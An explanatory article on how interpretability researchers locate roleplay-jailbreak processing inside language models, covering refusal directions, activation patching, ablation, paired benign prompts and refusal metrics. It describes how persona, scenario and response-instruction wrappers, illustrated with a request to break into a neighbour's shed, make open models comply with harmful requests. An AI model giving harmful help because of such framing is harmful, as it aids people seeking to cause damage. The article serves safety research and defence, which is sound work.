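# Locating jailbreak and roleplay processing inside language models

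## What is a roleplay jailbreak, and what does it mean to locate one inside a model?

A roleplay jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse, by placing the request inside a persona or a fictional scene. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies the computations inside neural networks, have been trying to find the parts of a model that cause this change from refusing to answering. Most of their results concern fairly small models with downloadable weights, because the work requires inspecting and editing the numbers inside the network, which outsiders cannot do with a commercial chatbot.

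### Refusal, jailbreaks and the roleplay wrapper

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. At that stage it can continue harmful text as readily as harmless text. They then train it further on sample conversations and on feedback from people or other models. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes this second stage as teaching the model to play one character, the "AI Assistant", out of the many it could voice. The model also learns refusal in this stage, when safety training reinforces declining harmful requests. Refusal depends on the same weights as the model's grammar and general knowledge, so the wording of a prompt can disrupt it.

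*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early definition of a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a prompt P, which asks for something safety training rules out, by submitting a modified prompt P′. Some of the paper's modifications put the request in a text encoding that few people could read at sight. A roleplay jailbreak keeps the harmful request word for word in ordinary language and changes only the text around it.

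*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) calls those surroundings a roleplay wrapper and its parts segments. Suppose the request asks how to get into a neighbour's locked garden shed. The persona segment casts the model as a retired burglar who advises a television drama. The scenario segment presents the request as the director's question at a script meeting. The response instructions, which come last, ask for an answer in character and in a set format. Each segment is a separate piece of text, so a researcher can remove one without changing the others or the request.

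Chowdhury and colleagues wrote four such wrappers, with roles such as a threat analyst and a military intelligence officer, and tried them on four open models of roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the bare harmful requests, depending on the model and the set of requests, and between 0% and 10.4% of the wrapped ones, averaged over the four wrappers. Part of the drop might come from a difference in system messages, because in three of the models the bare prompts had a one-line system message that the wrapped prompts lacked. The fourth, Google's Gemma, takes no system message, and its refusals also fell steeply.

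A model can refuse less often without giving more harmful help. When playing the burglar, for example, it might tell a long anecdote without explaining how to break into the shed. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore scored harmful compliance separately, defining it as concrete help that materially advances the harmful aim, whether or not a disclaimer comes first. They put responses that neither refused nor gave such help in a third group.

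### One prompt through a transformer

Almost all current chat models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of similar layers. When a model receives the bare shed request, software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. That list is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector to which every later part of the network adds its output. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that many of these studies use, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers.

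Each layer makes two additions. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, slightly simplified, the stream x at position i changes as follows:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁ … xᵢ)

xᵢ (next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The attention step consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head assigns a weight to the current position and every earlier one, then adds a weighted blend of information from those positions to the current stream. A head might bring information from "neighbour's" and "locked" to the position of "shed". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms only the information already at the current position. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a head brings "Golden Gate" to the position of "Bridge", and an MLP layer can then combine the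 two into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge.

In these equations, layers only add to the stream, so its value at any depth is its starting value plus the sum of what the heads and MLP layers have written since. A researcher can therefore isolate one component's contribution and swap it for another. Information also flows only forwards along the text, so response instructions that come after the request cannot alter the activations at the request's own tokens. They can affect the answer only through activations at later positions.

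After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next one. Whether an answer opens with an apology or the first step of a plan depends on the scores at the final position.

Chat software puts each message into a chat template, a fixed frame of marker tokens that shows who is speaking. The template, not the user's text, supplies the end of the prompt: a few assistant-start tokens that mark the start of the model's turn. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has four of them: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a blank line. The network processes these tokens last before it produces a word. Because they are the same in every prompt, any difference in their activations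 between prompts must come from elsewhere in the prompt.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested the role of these closing tokens by deleting every template token after the request. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2. They suggest that the refusal signal may not form fully until the model has processed those tokens. The test is blunt, since deleting the tokens also produces a prompt that chat training did not prepare the model for. More than half of the refusals also survived in every model. The drop in refusals is still a good reason to look closely at the place where the answer begins.

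### Directions and sparse features

An activation is the list of numbers that a component or the residual stream holds at one point for one prompt. Just as two numbers give a location on a sheet of paper, 4,096 numbers give a location in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is a way of moving through that space. Much of the research assumes that some concepts correspond to directions. Moving an activation along one of these directions should strengthen the concept, and measuring how far the activation already lies along it should show how strongly the concept is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

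The usual way to find a direction is to subtract averages. Arditi and colleagues ran a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones through a model, and recorded activations at each layer and at each template token after the instruction. For a given layer and token, the difference-in-means direction is

r = μ − ν

where μ is the average activation over the harmful prompts and ν the average over the harmless ones.

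Suppose, for example, that activations have only two dimensions. Two harmful prompts give the activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), and two harmless ones give (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so their difference is r = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8). We measure how far a prompt lies along this direction by multiplying its activation and the direction entry by entry and adding the results. The harmful prompts score 6.4 and 9.2, and the harmless ones score 3.0 and 2.6.

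Steering adds the direction r to an activation. Adding r to the harmless activation (1, 3) gives (4, 7), which scores 8.0 and sits among the harmful prompts. Erasing the direction instead subtracts an activation's whole component along r. Doing this to the harmful activation (4, 5) leaves (0.16, −0.12), which scores zero. Both harmless prompts scored higher than that, so erasing a direction goes further than making a harmful prompt resemble a harmless one. Arditi and colleagues used both kinds of edit to identify a refusal direction, which most work on jailbreak mechanisms now takes as its starting point.

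The subtraction picks up every difference between the two sets, including unwanted ones. If the harmful prompts are longer, or concern computers more often, r will partly point towards length or computers. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore wrote a benign counterpart for each harmful request, with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. The shed request would be paired with a question about getting into your own shed after losing the key.

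Researchers can also learn the units from data by training an auxiliary network, often a sparse autoencoder, to express each activation as a combination of a few elements from a large dictionary. These elements are called sparse features, and many respond to something a person can name.

### What a localisation claim asserts

Locating a behaviour in a component means finding that changing the component at a particular token position changes the behaviour. A full statement of the claim also gives the model, the prompts, the value that replaced the original activation and the scoring method, because changing any of these can change the result. This causal claim needs a control, since an edit that garbled the model's output would also lower the refusal count.

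Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the prompt from the model's activations. A probe could almost certainly tell wrapped prompts from bare ones at many layers, since the wrapper adds whole paragraphs of text. This result is easy to mistake for locating the jailbreak, but it would show only that the information can be read at those layers. The model's answer might not depend on it at all.

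The claim to have found a circuit is stronger. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the model's computational graph that produces a behaviour. Its nodes are components or features, and its edges are the flow of information between them. Finding one influential head does not show which earlier components feed it, which later ones use its output, or whether other heads could do the same work. The survey criticises the use of the same name for very different kinds of evidence, and counts a successful intervention as much weaker support than the precise identification of a mechanism. The main studies of roleplay are careful about this distinction. Chowdhury and colleagues report causal influence but not a uniquely identified circuit. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, say they have found a direction that mediates the effect, but not the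 mechanism by which it does so.

### Hidden harm, weakened refusal or another character

A roleplay wrapper could work by making the model represent a harmful request as harmless, so that it processes a question about breaking into a shed as a question about a television script. If so, the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests should shrink at the tokens of the request. Wei and colleagues propose a related idea about training, called mismatched generalisation, in which models learn to handle far more kinds of text than safety training covers and answer prompts of the uncovered kinds without any safety consideration.

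A second hypothesis is that the model still recognizes the request as harmful, but the roleplay wrapper weakens refusal. The model's activations would then differ between harmful and harmless requests at the request tokens, and this difference would fade by the assistant-start tokens. This is closer to what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives, in which training to follow instructions conflicts with training to refuse. They classify a well-known persona jailbreak of the time this way. However, they designed prompts and counted answers without examining activations, and their two failure modes concern training, so their work does not settle what happens inside the model.

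The third hypothesis is that a roleplay jailbreak works by changing the character the model plays. If post-training mainly teaches a model to play the Assistant, and refusing is part of that character, then a prompt that introduces a competing character may lead the model to behave differently. Lu and colleagues tested three models on prompts that assign personas likely to go along with harmful requests. Between 65.3% and 88.5% of the responses were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions alone. Those rates cannot separate the effect of a character from that of being told to comply. A steering experiment in the same paper is more informative. When the researchers pushed activations towards the Assistant, harmful responses fell significantly but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. Mostly the model still engaged with the question but redirected it towards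 a harmless answer, which looks more like a change of character than the return of a refusal reflex.

Chowdhury and colleagues found evidence against a simple version of this story. Averaged over three models, the persona segment alone raised harmful compliance only from 13.9% to 17.7%, while the complete wrapper raised it to 80.2%. The two groups may be studying somewhat different things, since an intelligence officer is a respectable professional, while many of the personas in the other data set are extremists.

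Each hypothesis points to a different defence. If roleplay hides the harm from the model, a monitor that reads harmfulness from the model's activations will miss it too, and the model needs safety training on a wider range of framings. If roleplay only weakens refusal, such a monitor should keep working even after the model has begun to comply. Zhao and colleagues built one that matched or beat Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier, across three families of jailbreak. Some of these jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely in place. If a competing character is responsible, it might be better to hold the model to its default character. Lu and colleagues did this by keeping activations within the Assistant's normal range, which cut harmful responses to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no loss on their capability tests.

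Both hypotheses can also be true. Zhong and Li report that steering towards a compliant persona suppresses refusal late in the network, after the refusal signal has formed. In that case, the jailbreak would weaken refusal through the character, and researchers who found a faint refusal signal at the assistant-start tokens would still need to determine what weakened it.

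## How do activation patching and causal tracing find the parts that matter?

Activation patching is the most common way to test whether a component causes a change in a model's answer. A researcher saves an activation from a run on one prompt, inserts it into a run on a different prompt and measures how much the output changes. The method has several other names, including interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis. Some papers also call it causal tracing, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) advise against this in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, because many researchers use that name for one version that damages the prompt with random noise.

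### Three runs and a score

Suppose a model refuses the bare request about the neighbour's shed and answers it when the retired-burglar wrapper surrounds it. To test one attention head, a researcher runs the model three times:

1. Run the plain prompt, which the model refuses, and save the head's output.
2. Run the wrapped prompt, which gets compliance, without changing anything.
3. Run the wrapped prompt again, but replace the head's output with the one saved from the plain run. The network computes everything after that point as usual.

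The two prompts have different lengths, so a researcher needs matching positions to copy the head's output from one run to the other. The assistant-start tokens are the same in both prompts, so the researcher can copy the output at each of these tokens.

The result also needs a number. The score that the model gives a possible next token is called a logit. A simple refusal score is the logit of a word that usually opens a refusal minus the logit of a word that usually opens a compliant answer. Say this score is +4 on the plain prompt, −2 on the wrapped prompt and +1 on the wrapped prompt with the head patched. The share of the lost refusal score that the patch recovers is

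(patched − wrapped) / (plain − wrapped) = (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 50%

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) scales the logit difference this way, so that 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), a study of how post-training affects refusal, applies the same formula to harmful and harmless prompts, using the most probable refusal token and the most probable compliance token.

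Patching a head changes the input to every later component, so a score of 50% includes the effects of what those components do with the head's output, not just the head's own contribution. If this head acts mainly through a second head, patching the second one might also recover 50%, and adding the two scores would count one effect twice. The score can also fall below zero, when a patch makes the model more likely to comply.

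### From one patch to a map

Researchers repeat the patched run for each component to find out which ones matter. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so testing every head takes 1,024 patched runs for each pair of prompts. The results form a grid of layers by heads, which makes the influential heads easy to spot.

*Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), a study of abstract reasoning in models that process images, has a typical map of this kind for the 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. Most heads had almost no effect, and a few accounted for nearly all of the total effect. Disabling the three strongest heads lowered accuracy on a set of visual puzzles more than disabling three random heads, which served as a control. Without that control, the drop might only show that the model works less well with any three heads missing.

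A sweep over the residual stream uses a grid of layers and token positions instead. Replacing the whole stream at the final position after the last layer always recovers the plain-prompt answer, because the model's next-token prediction is computed from there. The useful results are the layer at which patches at that position start to work, and which earlier positions work at layers before that. With a roleplay wrapper, the grid covers only the tokens that both prompts share.

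Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large units such as the residual stream and moving to smaller ones. Chowdhury and colleagues did this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They replaced the residual stream at the assistant-start tokens to find candidate layers, then replaced attention and MLP outputs separately. Next they tested individual heads inside the attention modules that had an effect. Finally, they patched small groups of heads together and compared them with random groups of the same size.

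The highest of a thousand noisy scores is usually an overestimate, so researchers should choose heads using one set of prompts and test them on another. Chowdhury and colleagues fixed their choices on one set of requests before testing them on others, but at least 230 of the 258 requests in the final test had appeared in earlier analyses for the same project. They describe the result as a replication at fixed sites, not an independent test.

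Some researchers patch a window of several neighbouring layers at once, because patching one layer often has little effect. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) used this approach in two small models. It took 160 pairs of adversarial and benign prompts, patched windows of one or three layers and up to six tokens, and counted how often the patch triggered a refusal. Windows make a weak pattern look stronger. Zhang and Nanda compared the peak effect of patching a window with the sum of the effects of patching its layers one at a time, and in one set of tests the window's peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high. The extra effect comes from the layers acting together, so the result can't be attributed to the middle layer.

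### Patching in two directions

In the shed example, the activation moves from the plain prompt into the wrapped one. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and it tests whether restoring a component is sufficient to bring refusal back. They call the reverse noising, where the activation moves from the wrapped prompt into the plain one. This tests whether the component is necessary for refusal on the plain prompt.

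The two tests can disagree. Suppose the wrapper disrupts two heads, A and B. If the model refuses only when both heads work normally, restoring A in the wrapped run doesn't bring refusal back, because B is still disrupted, but disrupting A in the plain run stops the refusal. If either head can produce a refusal by itself, restoring A in the wrapped run brings refusal back, but the model still refuses when A is disrupted in the plain run, because B works normally there.

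| How A and B produce refusal | Plain activation into wrapped run | Wrapped activation into plain run |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads must work | No effect from patching either head | Patching either head breaks refusal |
| Either head is enough | Patching either head restores refusal | No effect from patching either head |

A researcher who patched in only one direction could therefore miss both heads. Real models do contain backups, and the best-known case is in the small model GPT-2, which completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Some heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When researchers disable one of them, another head that was mostly idle starts copying the name instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups replace about 70% of the lost effect, so disabling a head still has a measurable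 effect, but only roughly a third of what the head really contributes.

A late component's output also depends on the components before it, so restoring that output can restore their effects too. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". If random words replace the prompt, restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring back "Prize". Restoring the head's output isn't, because the neuron also depends on "Peace". Patching activations from the random prompt into the original run identifies the head, the neuron and both words. Similarly, a component that restores refusal under roleplay may only carry a difference that the wrapper caused much earlier.

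Chowdhury and colleagues patched in both directions and found very unequal effects. They compared prompts with and without the scenario segment, all of which included the response instructions but not the persona. In prompts with the scenario, replacing the outputs of three heads in one layer with their outputs from prompts without it reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 percentage points. The reverse patch raised it by only 20.5 points. For a group of heads connected with the response instructions, the fall was 29.5 points and the rise was 1.2. Harmful compliance under the wrapper seems to depend heavily on these heads, but their outputs alone are a poor substitute for the missing text. Presumably the text also changes other components, which the reverse patch did not change.

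### Random noise or a different prompt

Early work on causal tracing used noise instead of a second prompt. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) studied where a model retrieves a fact, such as the city in which the Eiffel Tower stands. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual prompts that it could complete and recorded the probability of the right answer, which averaged 27.0%. Then they added random noise to the vectors that represent the subject of the sentence, with a spread three times the normal variation between tokens. The average probability fell to 8.47%. Finally, they kept the noise and restored one activation at a time.

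Restoring the activation at the subject's last token, at the most effective layer for each prompt, raised the probability to 19.5% on average and recovered about 60% of what the noise had removed. With the same layer for every prompt, the best result was 15.0%, near the 15th layer, which recovered about 35% of the loss.

Noise is convenient because it works on any prompt, and some researchers still use it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), for example, follows the 2022 procedure closely. But the noise is unlike anything the model processed in training, so the model may make errors unrelated to the missing fact. The alternative is to swap a few tokens for similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", which gives the model a normal sentence with a different answer.

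Zhang and Nanda tested how much the choice between noise and swapped tokens matters. On 145 pairs of factual prompts, noise produced a clear peak in GPT-2 XL's MLP layers around layer 16, which almost disappeared with swapped tokens. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped tokens. They don't conclude that the noise results are illusory, and swapped tokens gave sharper results in some arithmetic tasks.

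They also repeated the search for the heads behind the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, for which earlier researchers had worked out a circuit. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects by probability, adding noise and swapping tokens each identified 6 of the 13 heads in the main groups, but not the same 6. Adding noise also made one head that is known to help with the task appear to harm it.

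The attention patterns suggest why. On normal sentences, the name movers give the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. With noise, they give the two names weights of 0.26 and 0.21. When Zhang and Nanda restored the heads that direct the name movers, the model recovered fully from the token swap but regained only about half of its logit difference after noise. The noise apparently damaged the mechanism as well as removing the information.

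The choice of metric changed the results too. GPT-2 small has two heads that work against the right answer, and Zhang and Nanda missed one of them when they swapped tokens and measured probability. Swapping tokens had already cut the probability of the right name to 0.03, so a patch could lower it by 0.03 at most, and detection required a fall of about 0.027. The logit difference has no such floor, and they found both heads when they used it. The same problem could easily arise with roleplay. If the wrapper has already reduced the probability of a refusal word to almost zero, a head that suppresses refusal further won't stand out in a map based on probability.

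The results also depend on which words the researcher changes. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the name movers when they altered the second mention of "John", but almost every version of the method detected all three name movers when they altered the two names at the start of the sentence. Patching reveals the components that process the difference between two prompts, so changing different words can reveal different heads. A study that removes a persona and one that removes response instructions may therefore identify different components without either being wrong.

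Adding noise to the words of the shed request would be a poor test of roleplay, because a roleplay wrapper leaves those words unchanged. Most roleplay studies swap whole prompts instead.

### Ablation and path patching

Ablation removes a component's contribution and doesn't always need a second prompt. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, which is simple, but zero isn't a neutral value for most components, and later layers may never have received it in training. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many prompts, which is usually closer to normal. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output from another prompt, which is the same operation as noising.

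Zero and mean ablation remove everything a component contributes, including parts unrelated to the behaviour. A head that matters for the prompt "The Colosseum is in", from Heimersheim and Nanda's guide, may help with the landmark, the use of English or the fact that the sentence is about a place, and zeroing it disrupts all of these. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence changes only the language. Similarly, zeroing a head that handles ordinary grammar could also lower the refusal count.

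*Matching Object or Relation?* also shows that an ablation result can hold for only one way of doing a task. Zeroing the three strongest heads in the Gemma model reduced the accuracy of its direct answers to chance. When the model could write out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy went back up to 100% with the same heads disabled.

Neither ablation nor ordinary patching shows how components are connected. If patching either of two heads changes the refusal score, the earlier head might act only through the later one, or it might also act on the output directly while the later head strengthens its signal. Both arrangements give the same results in an ordinary sweep. Path patching separates them by changing only what one chosen component receives from another and leaving every other route unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has more than 500,000 pairs of heads in different layers, before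 counting the MLP layers, so researchers normally reserve path patching for a few components they already suspect.

A cheaper approximation, attribution patching, uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two runs gives an estimate of what the real patch would do. One pass through the network then produces estimates for a great many connections. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, used a refined version to find out how a steering vector for refusal takes effect in three small models. To test the resulting circuit, they held every connection outside it at its unsteered value and calculated

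faithfulness = (circuit − unsteered) / (fully steered − unsteered)

This has the same form as the recovery formula in the shed example, but with a whole circuit in place of one head. About 10% of the connections recovered 85% of the steering effect. The other 90% recovered almost nothing, and random circuits twice the size of the selected circuit recovered less than 10%. These controls make it unlikely that a random tenth of the network would work as well. But this circuit accounts for the effect of steering, and a model that refuses without being steered may use other connections.

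### Direct logit attribution, direction edits and attribution graphs

Direct logit attribution divides the refusal score among the model's components without intervening on the model. This is possible because the components only add to the residual stream, so the score is a sum of their separate contributions, apart from a normalisation step. A score of −2, for example, might consist of −3 from one MLP layer, +2 from one head and −1 from everything else. The method counts only what a component adds directly to the output. A head that passes information about the request's harmfulness to a later MLP layer might score zero, even if the model couldn't refuse without it.

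The logit lens is a related method that converts the whole residual stream at an intermediate layer into word scores. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) applied it to 17 refusals and found that "sorry" was never the top word before layer 22 but was the top word in all 17 by layer 23. The paper cautions that this doesn't identify where the model comes to refuse. Earlier layers could have determined the refusal in a form that doesn't yet correspond to any particular word.

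Researchers can also test causation by adding a direction to the residual stream or removing it. If erasing the refusal direction stops a model from refusing, its refusals depend on something that lies along that direction. Unlike patching, though, the edit doesn't show which heads or MLP layers put it there. It may not even single out one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports geometrically distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, yet steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

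Direction edits also have wide side effects. Chowdhury and colleagues shifted activations towards the average value they have when the scenario segment is absent, which reduced harmful compliance in all four of their models. It also raised refusal of the matched benign requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. It is hard to claim that an edit has restored the model's original safety behaviour if the model then refuses almost everything. Arditi and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by checking how much removing a candidate direction changed the model's next-word predictions on harmless prompts.

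Attribution graphs aim to describe the whole chain of computation for one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained an auxiliary network to reproduce the output of a model's MLP layers using sparse features, then substituted it for those layers to make a replacement model that is easier to read. The graph's nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the candidate next words and error terms for what the features fail to reproduce. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. The full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it, typically cutting the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

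The replacement model is only an approximation. In an 18-layer test model, the largest version's most likely next word matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest predictions. Error terms make the outputs match exactly for an individual prompt, but the two networks could still produce the same output in different ways. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features in the original model and found that the effects generally matched the graph, with some deviations.

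The larger gap for work on jailbreaks is that attribution graphs don't explain attention. The method holds attention weights fixed at their values on the prompt, so a graph can show what information a head moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the first token. If a roleplay wrapper works by drawing attention away from the harmful request, the graph would leave out the most important step.

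### Refusals are longer than one word

Most of these methods grew up around tasks with a one-word answer, such as "Paris" or "Mary". A refusal is a whole response, and the model can begin one in many ways or change course halfway through. Researchers often use the first word as a stand-in. Arditi and colleagues add up the probability P of a few words that typically open a refusal and take the log-odds:

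refusal score = ln(P / (1 − P))

A probability of 0.95 gives a score of about 2.9, and a probability of 0.01 gives −4.6. Computing the score takes less compute than a full test because the model doesn't have to write a response. The shortcut looks reasonable in Llama-3 8B Instruct. *SDialog* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building and studying dialogue systems, reports an average probability of 0.95 for "I" as the first word after harmful requests. After harmless requests, the top word was "Here", with a probability of only 0.26.

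But "I" also begins many sentences that aren't refusals. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examined 658 cases in which a rewritten prompt drew no detectable refusal. Compared with the original prompts, the rewritten ones raised the typical probability of "I" as the first word from about 1 in 110,000 to about 1 in 4. The probability of one complete refusal sentence also rose by a large factor, but only to about 1 in 4,300. A researcher who scored the first word would correctly report a large move towards refusal, while one who counted refusals would correctly report none.

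Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, cause the opposite problem. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled many responses to harmful requests from two such models. Most began with "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refused, so a first-word score would count many refusals as compliance. The opening word still affected the outcome. Forcing the reasoning to start with a single safety-related word reduced the share of successful attacks from 49.2% to 20.1% in one model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the other.

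Cheng and colleagues extended patching to the whole response. They take a complete answer from the steered model and test the next-word prediction at each position, given all the words before it. They ignore positions where the steered and unsteered models would write the same word, and average the effects over the rest. As a final check, they let the model write freely and count how many responses avoid refusal.

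Four measures appear again and again in this work.

| Measure | What it compares | Where it works well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | The scores of a refusal opening and a compliant opening | Detecting partial effects of single components | Covers one word, and can rise when a patch only damages the model |
| KL divergence | The probabilities of all possible next words in two runs | Checking for side effects, or when no single word stands for the behaviour | Includes changes in tone or topic that have nothing to do with refusal |
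| Refusal rate | The share of full responses that decline | Confirming an effect on real answers | Hides partial effects, and treats every non-refusal alike |
| Harmful-compliance rate | The share of full responses that give the harmful help | Measuring the outcome that matters for safety | Expensive, and only as good as the judge |

KL divergence is the sum, over all tokens, of p × ln(p / q), where p is a token's probability in the reference run and q is its probability in the other run. It is zero when the two runs make identical predictions. In a roleplay study, a patch that only removed the burglar's manner of speaking would lower the KL divergence from the plain run and so score well, even if the model still explained how to open the shed.

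The shed example also shows why counting refusals is a bad way to search for components. Patching the head moved the refusal score from −2 to +1, which changes the likely first word, so the head would appear to be responsible for the entire refusal. Another head might move the score from −2 to −0.5. That recovers 25%, but the model still complies, so the count doesn't change. Two such heads could restore refusal together, yet each would look irrelevant when patched alone. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer continuous measures for exploring, and accept yes-or-no measures for confirming an already proposed circuit.

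The logit difference can improve even when a patch restores nothing. Suppose the refusal word scores 3 and the compliant word scores 5 on the wrapped prompt, a difference of −2. A patch that scrambles the model might reduce both scores to 1. The difference is then 0, and the formula gives 33% recovery. Checking the two scores separately would show that both had fallen.

The measures in the last two rows of the table can also disagree. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied an attack that supplies the opening words of the model's own reply. Under the attack, and under control edits that had no real effect on it, two models refused at most 4% of the time, but the share of responses with harmful content was 48–59% in one model and 13–18% in the other. Harmful content fell whenever refusal came back, so refusal rate was good enough to rank the interventions, but on its own it would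 have made the two models look equally dangerous.

Some researchers use a graded score in place of a yes-or-no judgement. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) uses StrongREJECT, in which another language model marks whether a response refuses and rates how specific and how convincing the harmful content is, each from 1 to 5. The ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the score is

(1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

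A response that doesn't refuse and gets a 3 for specificity and a 5 for convincingness scores (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. The burglar's anecdote would score much lower.

All of these full-response measures depend on how the responses are labeled. For some of their results, Chowdhury and colleagues used a keyword screen that looks for 20 refusal phrases near the start of a response and 11 signs of step-by-step content anywhere in it. For the patching experiments they used a language model as judge, and they report no representative human check of its labels. They did calculate how many labels would have to change to remove an effect. The 56.2-point fall in harmful compliance is based on 516 labels, two for each of 258 requests, and at least 145 of them would have to change to remove it. The 1.2-point rise from the reverse patch on the response-instruction heads would disappear if three labels changed.

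## How are paired prompts built so that only the roleplay differs?

Patching reveals the components that process the difference between two prompts, so researchers have to control that difference. The wrapped shed request adds a retired burglar, a script meeting and a set of formatting rules to the bare request. It is also many times longer, has different wording and layout, brings up television, and gives the model several new instructions. Patching between these two prompts could not distinguish a head that responds to long prompts from one that responds to personas.

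Prompt length alone can affect how a model behaves. *Constitutional adapters* (2026), which compares defences against jailbreaks, found that a protective system message worked less well as padding lengthened the prompt, until the model did worse with the message than without it. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) padded AI agents' tasks with up to 200,000 tokens and found that performance dropped sharply starting at about 100,000 tokens. A roleplay wrapper is only a paragraph or two, so its length is probably a smaller worry than its extra instructions.

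### A benign twin for every harmful request

A common shortcut is to compare harmful requests from a safety benchmark with harmless ones from a general collection of instructions. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong. The researchers trained classifiers on activations from such unmatched sets and got more than 98% accuracy. They then had a language model rewrite the harmful requests with harmless content but the same grammar and length, for example by replacing a bomb with bread. On requests from AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 harmful requests, accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 99.5% for the originals but 20.6% for the harmless rewrites, which means the classifier labelled about four in five of the rewrites as harmful. Accuracy rose to 96.0% when the researchers rephrased the rewrites, so the classifier seems to have learned how benchmark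 requests are phrased. A difference-in-means direction computed from the same unmatched sets could easily pick up the same phrasing.

Chowdhury and colleagues guard against this by writing benign counterparts, or twins, for their harmful requests. They took the harmful requests from AdvBench and from HarmBench, a similar benchmark that supplied another 400. Each pair gives four prompts, because the harmful request and its twin each appear both plain and wrapped.

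The arithmetic shows what the twin is for. Let h and b be the activations on the plain harmful request and its plain twin, and suppose the wrapper adds the same vector w to both because of its length, layout and talk of television. The plain difference is h − b. The wrapped difference is

(h + w) − (b + w) = h − b

Subtracting the wrapped harmless request from the wrapped harmful one cancels any effect the wrapper has equally on both. If the result is not h − b, the difference without the wrapper, then the wrapper has affected harmful and harmless requests differently. The cancellation is only approximate because effects in real networks do not simply add, and the comparison does not identify which part of the wrapper caused any remaining change.

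The method also depends on the quality of the twins, which nobody independently validated. One AdvBench twin still asked for something harmful, and another was malformed. Removing these two from the later steering and patching results changed no effect by more than 0.81 percentage points. In five pairs the two requests were identical, so the researchers left those pairs out when they compared activations.

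The answers to the wrapped twins are a bigger concern. Llama answered 258 of them inside a wrapper with the scenario and response instructions but no persona. The judge marked only 14.3% of the answers as useful and 57.4% as repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. It also found harmful help in 31.4%, although the requests were meant to be harmless. The wrapper may have made the model more likely to produce harmful material, or the judge may have misread defensive advice. The counts can't show which happened, but in either case the wrapped twins are not a clean baseline.

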